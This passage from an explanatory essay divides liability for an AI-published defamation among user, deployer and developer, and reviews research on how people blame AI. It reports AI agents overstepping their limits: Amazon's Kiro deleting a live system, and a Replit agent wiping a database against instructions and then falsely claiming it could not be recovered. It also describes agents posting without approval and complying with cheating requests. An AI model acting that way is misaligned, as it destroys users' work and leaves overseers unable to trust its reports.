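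It would also be hard to say whether the person is the model, which serves millions of people at once, or Dana's own agent, with its instructions and saved notes. If it is Dana's agent, she could delete it the day after the caterer complains. A company can dissolve itself too, but it is registered, has directors and must follow rules about paying creditors first.

The best argument for the proposal concerns agents whose owners nobody can find, such as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh. If every agent needed a registered identity and minimum insurance before it could open an account, its victims would have someone to sue. But many countries require owners to register and insure their cars without making cars legal persons, and the same approach would work for agents. Operators who wanted to remain anonymous would also be the least likely to register.

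None of the practical benefits depends on treating the assistant as a person. If an assistant became a moral agent with interests of its own, letting it own things might be justified for reasons other than practical needs such as paying caterers.

### What changes the shares

In the polishing version, Dana should pay the whole $60,000. She knew the accusation was false, and the developer had no practical way to recognise a lie about a local caterer in a draft she presented as her own. Her knowledge would also satisfy the actual-malice standard if the caterer were a public figure, and an American court could add punitive damages.

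The delegation version usually involves a separate deployer, whose software connects the model to Dana's publishing account. One incident that Medsker and Virmani discuss shows why the details of that connection matter. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service that customers use to track their costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that Amazon required two people to approve such changes when humans made them but had never extended the rule to agents. If they are right, Amazon deserves a large share of the responsibility, because no individual engineer could have corrected that omission.

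In the other incident, an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database in 2025 although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to touch the data. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be recovered. Afterwards, Replit automatically separated live databases from development databases. Lemkin had given a clear instruction, but only Replit could make the software enforce it.

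The invented percentages below apply these points to Dana.

| Facts | Dana | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing: Dana made up the conviction | 100%, $60,000 | None | None |
| Polishing: the assistant changed "charged" to "convicted" | 60%, $36,000 | None | 40%, $24,000 |
| Drafting: the assistant invented the conviction | 70%, $42,000 | None | 30%, $18,000 |
| Delegation: Dana turned on automatic posting after a warning | 60%, $36,000 | 10%, $6,000 | 30%, $18,000 |
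| Delegation: the deployer turned on automatic posting by default | 40%, $24,000 | 30%, $18,000 | 30%, $18,000 |
| Delegation: the agent posted although Dana had told it to wait for approval | 15%, $9,000 | 35%, $21,000 | 50%, $30,000 |

Dana bears a smaller share of responsibility when the assistant changes "charged" to "convicted" than when it invents a conviction in a new profile, because in the first case she wrote a true sentence and asked only for better prose. She should still have reread the edited version. In the delegation version, the developer's share stays at 30% whether Dana or the deployer turned on automatic posting, since the model invented the same falsehood. The developer's share rises to 50% when the agent ignores an instruction to wait, because the model has then failed twice. Dana still bears some responsibility in that case because she sent a hostile instruction to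 a system that could publish.

The deployer could be partly responsible in the drafting version too. If it had advertised the assistant as a source of fact-checked profiles, it would have given Dana more reason to trust the accusation and encouraged her not to check it. A court might then assign 50% of the responsibility to Dana ($30,000), 30% to the deployer ($18,000) and 20% to the developer ($12,000).

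The shares can also change over time. Suppose the deployer had turned on automatic posting by default, $20,000 in orders was lost before Dana saw the post, and another $40,000 was lost after she learned it was false and left it up. The first $20,000 would be divided as in the table, with Dana owing $8,000 and the deployer and developer $6,000 each. Dana alone would owe the other $40,000, bringing her total to $48,000, twice what she would have owed if the entire loss had occurred before she saw the post.

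## How judgments about AI assistance go wrong

When a court assigns 70% of the fault to Dana, it relies on somebody's judgment of what she and the assistant each did. Experiments with thousands of ordinary people, some acting as mock jurors, have found several kinds of error in such judgments. Some errors favour the user and others the company, so a judge can't correct for them just by being stricter with one side.

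### Calling it a tool and blaming it anyway

People who call an assistant a tool may still treat it as something more. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people one short story each about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility as another car with right of way approaches. The driver's car had an AI assistant that gave advice either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The researchers varied the kind of assistant, whether it was switched on, and whether the cars crashed, producing eight versions of the story. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

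When there was a crash, switching the assistant on lowered the driver's average responsibility rating by 28 points (0.54 standard deviations) and raised the assistant's by 47 (0.95). When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating fell by 43 points (0.95 standard deviations) and the assistant's rose by 137 (3.49), so participants rated the two about equally responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Yet participants described the assistant as a tool in every version.

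A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a non-AI warning system, and every story ended in a crash. Switching this system on did not raise its rating. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, which was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. But 17 points is fairly close to 28, so the experiments are better evidence that people hold an AI device responsible than that they excuse the person using it.

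Even the AI assistant got little of the blame. After a crash, participants rated the switched-off assistant an average of 143 points less responsible than the driver. The driver's rating could not exceed 100, so that assistant averaged −43 at most. The active assistant averaged 47 points higher, or 4 at most. On average, then, participants denied that the switched-off assistant was responsible and were at most undecided about the active one.

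Longin and colleagues found that the active assistant scored 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash, which they call an outcome bias. But the difference may be reasonable. A lookout who shouts a warning helps to save the ship if the helmsman turns in time, but does not help to wreck it if the helmsman ignores the warning.

A judge can check for this error by imagining the same case without AI. If Dana had copied the conviction from an out-of-date printed directory, few people would excuse her for not checking it. The judge should excuse her more for relying on the assistant only if the judge can name a relevant difference between the two sources, such as a promise from the deployer that it had checked the facts.

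### Penalising the use of AI

Porsdam Mann and colleagues predicted that people who use language models would lose credit for good results without escaping blame for bad ones. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the public's view with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed and then published a blog post that Robin had written without AI, generated with a standard language model, or generated with a model personalised on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

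The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for a post Robin had written without AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the comparison.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
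| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Only the losses of credit with the standard model and the two British increases in blame were statistically significant. Using AI never significantly reduced Robin's blame. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." The lack of any significant reduction is discouraging for Dana, who does almost the same thing as Robin in the drafting version.

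Two differences may explain why these answers seem to conflict with the driving experiment, in which an active assistant made the human look less responsible. Robin had time to read the post and chose to publish it, while the driver had to act at once in poor visibility. Earp and colleagues also asked only about Robin, so participants could not blame the model.

The British participants may have made a different error. Robin was equally careless in all three versions, so the extra 11 to 13 points look like a penalty for using AI at all. The participants could reply that a language model is a riskier source than the websites Robin used when writing without one, and many people would have thought so in 2023, when Earp and colleagues collected the data. Anyone inclined to judge Dana especially harshly can ask whether she would deserve the same judgment if she had copied the lie from a website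 she had no better reason to trust.

### Mistaking a vague instruction for an innocent one

In the delegation version, Dana never told the agent to lie. People sometimes leave an instruction vague because they would be ashamed to give a clear one, so a judge could be wrong to take the omission as a sign that she didn't want the agent to lie.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In one, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways:

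- When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.
- When they had to tell the program exactly what to report for each number, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data for the program to learn from, about 50% were honest.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

The results were very similar in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. The dial made it easiest to cheat without explicitly telling the program what to do.

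Typed instructions, which are closer to Dana's, had a weaker effect. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no evidence that they asked for more from a machine than from a human. In a similar experiment on tax, people did ask machines to declare slightly less income than they asked humans to declare (82.9% against 85.0%). Typing a vague sentence to an assistant is therefore much weaker evidence of a dishonest purpose than turning a dial to maximum profit.

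Köbis and colleagues found a larger difference in how often human and AI agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages may not apply to the agent Dana uses. But a user who knows that her agent never refuses can hand it a shameful job without the risk of refusal she would face with a person.

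The most effective safeguard in these experiments was a blunt prohibition at the end of the user's request. Dana could have added "show me everything before you post it" in a few seconds. If she left that out and stood to gain from not knowing what the agent would do, the judge has reason to doubt that her vagueness was innocent. The deployer also deserves scrutiny if it designed the controls so that users could get dishonest results without asking for them.

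### Blaming the nearest human

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the crash to describe the common error of blaming a person who had little control, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

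Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. The autopilot had behaved as its certification required, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

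Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, which makes Flight 447 a debatable example. The operators in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant have a better excuse. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. This made the accident much worse, but it was sensible given what their instruments showed.

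People who check an AI's output can end up in the same position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's recommendation of an unsuitable medicine. Overruling the AI could be risky too. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments suggesting that lay jurors are more likely to hold a doctor liable if the doctor rejected an AI's advice. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), people shifted responsibility for a shared error onto the human member of a team, even when they were that human.

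In the drafting version, Dana could have checked the conviction and had as long as she liked to do it, so she isn't a moral crumple zone. Suppose instead that she is an employee who must approve 300 AI-written profiles in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each, which is too little time to search court records. Her employer can say that a human approved every profile, but the employer made it impossible for her to check them properly.

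A sign of this error is a gap between a person's formal authority and what they could see and do in the time they had. Judgments also go wrong when people make them too quickly. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled. The safety driver bore some blame because she had been looking down, but the police chief had spoken before anyone had examined the software.

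Elish contrasts these accidents with the overdoses caused by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in the 1980s. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians, who could not see the error, largely escaped blame.

### Hiding behind the AI

Companies can also benefit from the opposite error, in which the AI takes the blame and no human does. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Everyday talk of chatbots that "hallucinate" and AI "companions" encourages people to treat AI this way, but Wasserziehr points out that nobody calls an industrial machine "strong", although it can lift far more than a person.

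Users shift blame onto AI too. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment from September 2026, students with open access to ChatGPT were more likely to claim credit for correct answers and to hold the AI responsible for wrong ones. The bias was smaller among students who had been prompted to reflect on their own thinking. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* suggests that an AI is a convenient target because it doesn't suffer from punishment or criticism, whereas blaming a person risks accusing someone innocent.

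Blaming an AI would do less damage if the blame always passed to the company behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined who receives that blame. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

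Three participants divided the fault identically in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer. Another increased the remaining shares roughly in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so the deployer's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be divided among the other three.

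After all participants lost the option of blaming the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it. Much of this came from enlarging everyone's share in proportion, which is a defensible way to reassign the AI's share. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice.

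If a jury raised the caterer's share of responsibility from 10% to 25%, as the third participant did for the manuscript's author, a court that deducts the victim's share would award the caterer $9,000 less.

A judge should look for sentences that make "the AI" the subject where a person made a decision. "The AI posted the accusation" is true in the delegation version but less useful than "Dana connected the agent to her account, and the deployer turned on automatic posting." *Rethinking personhood and agency* makes a similar point about the phrase "the system decided", which can make people feel entitled to follow a recommendation without examining it.

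### What the word "tool" conceals

Replacing "the AI" with "the tool" would not solve the problem, because writers who call AI a tool often go on to list what it does. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education and counted how often a verb of action followed a mention of AI, as in "AI generates feedback". Publications that presented AI mainly as a tool had about 119 such verbs per 100 records, compared with about 88 in those that presented it as a partner in conversation.

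Poudyal counted words, using automatic rules that only approximate grammar, so the figures don't measure how much any system contributed. They do show that readers can't tell from the label "tool" how active a system the author is describing. A company could describe both Dana's polishing assistant and her delegated agent as "writing tools" in its brochure.

The same publications mentioned AI 2,050 times and its providers or developers only 25 times. The rules found about 800 passive constructions, and 780 of them left out who acted. A typical example is "The outputs should be verified", which sounds like a rule but doesn't specify who must do the verifying. If a newsletter company's policy contained that sentence, managers could say they had required a check, while every employee could say it was someone else's job.

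Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that describing an AI as a tool or as an agent changed how people saw it and, in turn, how they allocated responsibility. In Cao's summary, describing the AI as an agent shifts some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer, even if the artist chose the final work.

Dana's lawyer therefore has a reason to call the AI an "agent", and the developer's lawyer has a reason to call it a "tool". The judge can retell the case using the other side's word. If the verdict changes, it depended on the choice of word, because what Dana typed, read and published is the same in both versions.

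### Is blaming the AI a mistake?

If today's assistants can't deserve blame, people who blame them seem to be wrong. Their judgments also change for reasons that should not matter. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame at 49.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers kept the user's instruction the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's average rating fell to 28.2.

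Naming the developer also reduced people's ratings of the user, but not of the AI. The lower ratings could be reasonable if participants thought the developer had misled the user, but the story said only that the developer had skipped its safety tests, which doesn't make the user's instruction any less careless. A judge can test for this error by adding a party to the account or removing one. Dana's share of the bill may change, but her blame shouldn't, unless that party affected her knowledge or control.

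There is also a good case for treating people's blame of AI as evidence. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants' blame depended on who chose the harmful method. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's blame averaged 86.7 and the AI's 47.4. When the AI chose the method, the AI's blame rose to 73.7 and the user's fell to 49.7. Philosophers and lawyers also treat that choice as important, and courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm.

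People don't seem to judge the AI as they would a human wrongdoer either. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the banks, the human received a blame rating of about 94, some 20 points more than the AI had received for the same choice. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* also found that people take control into account. They judged the supervisor more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, but judged the other people and companies connected with the AI more responsible when it was fully autonomous.

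When people blame an AI, they may sometimes be objecting to how somebody built it. One mock juror in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave the AI 20% of the fault for revealing confidential text and gave the deployer more, because it was "up to the deployer to teach it that". Participants also blamed the AI more often in the two cases where the deployer had helped cause the harm (about 40% and 37% of judgments) than in the two where the deployer had not (16% and 10%).

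It is less clear whether people blame AI because they imagine it has a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak connection, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, but they asked participants about the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

When ordinary people blame an AI, their judgment therefore helps show where a harmful choice was made, but it is poor evidence of who should answer for it. If jurors say that the agent was to blame for the false conviction, they have probably noticed that Dana did not choose the lie. The judge can then ask them what the agent should have done differently and who could have made it do so. If they say it should have searched the court records before accusing anyone, they have a complaint against the developer. If they say it should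 have waited for approval, the judge needs to find out who allowed it to post without approval.
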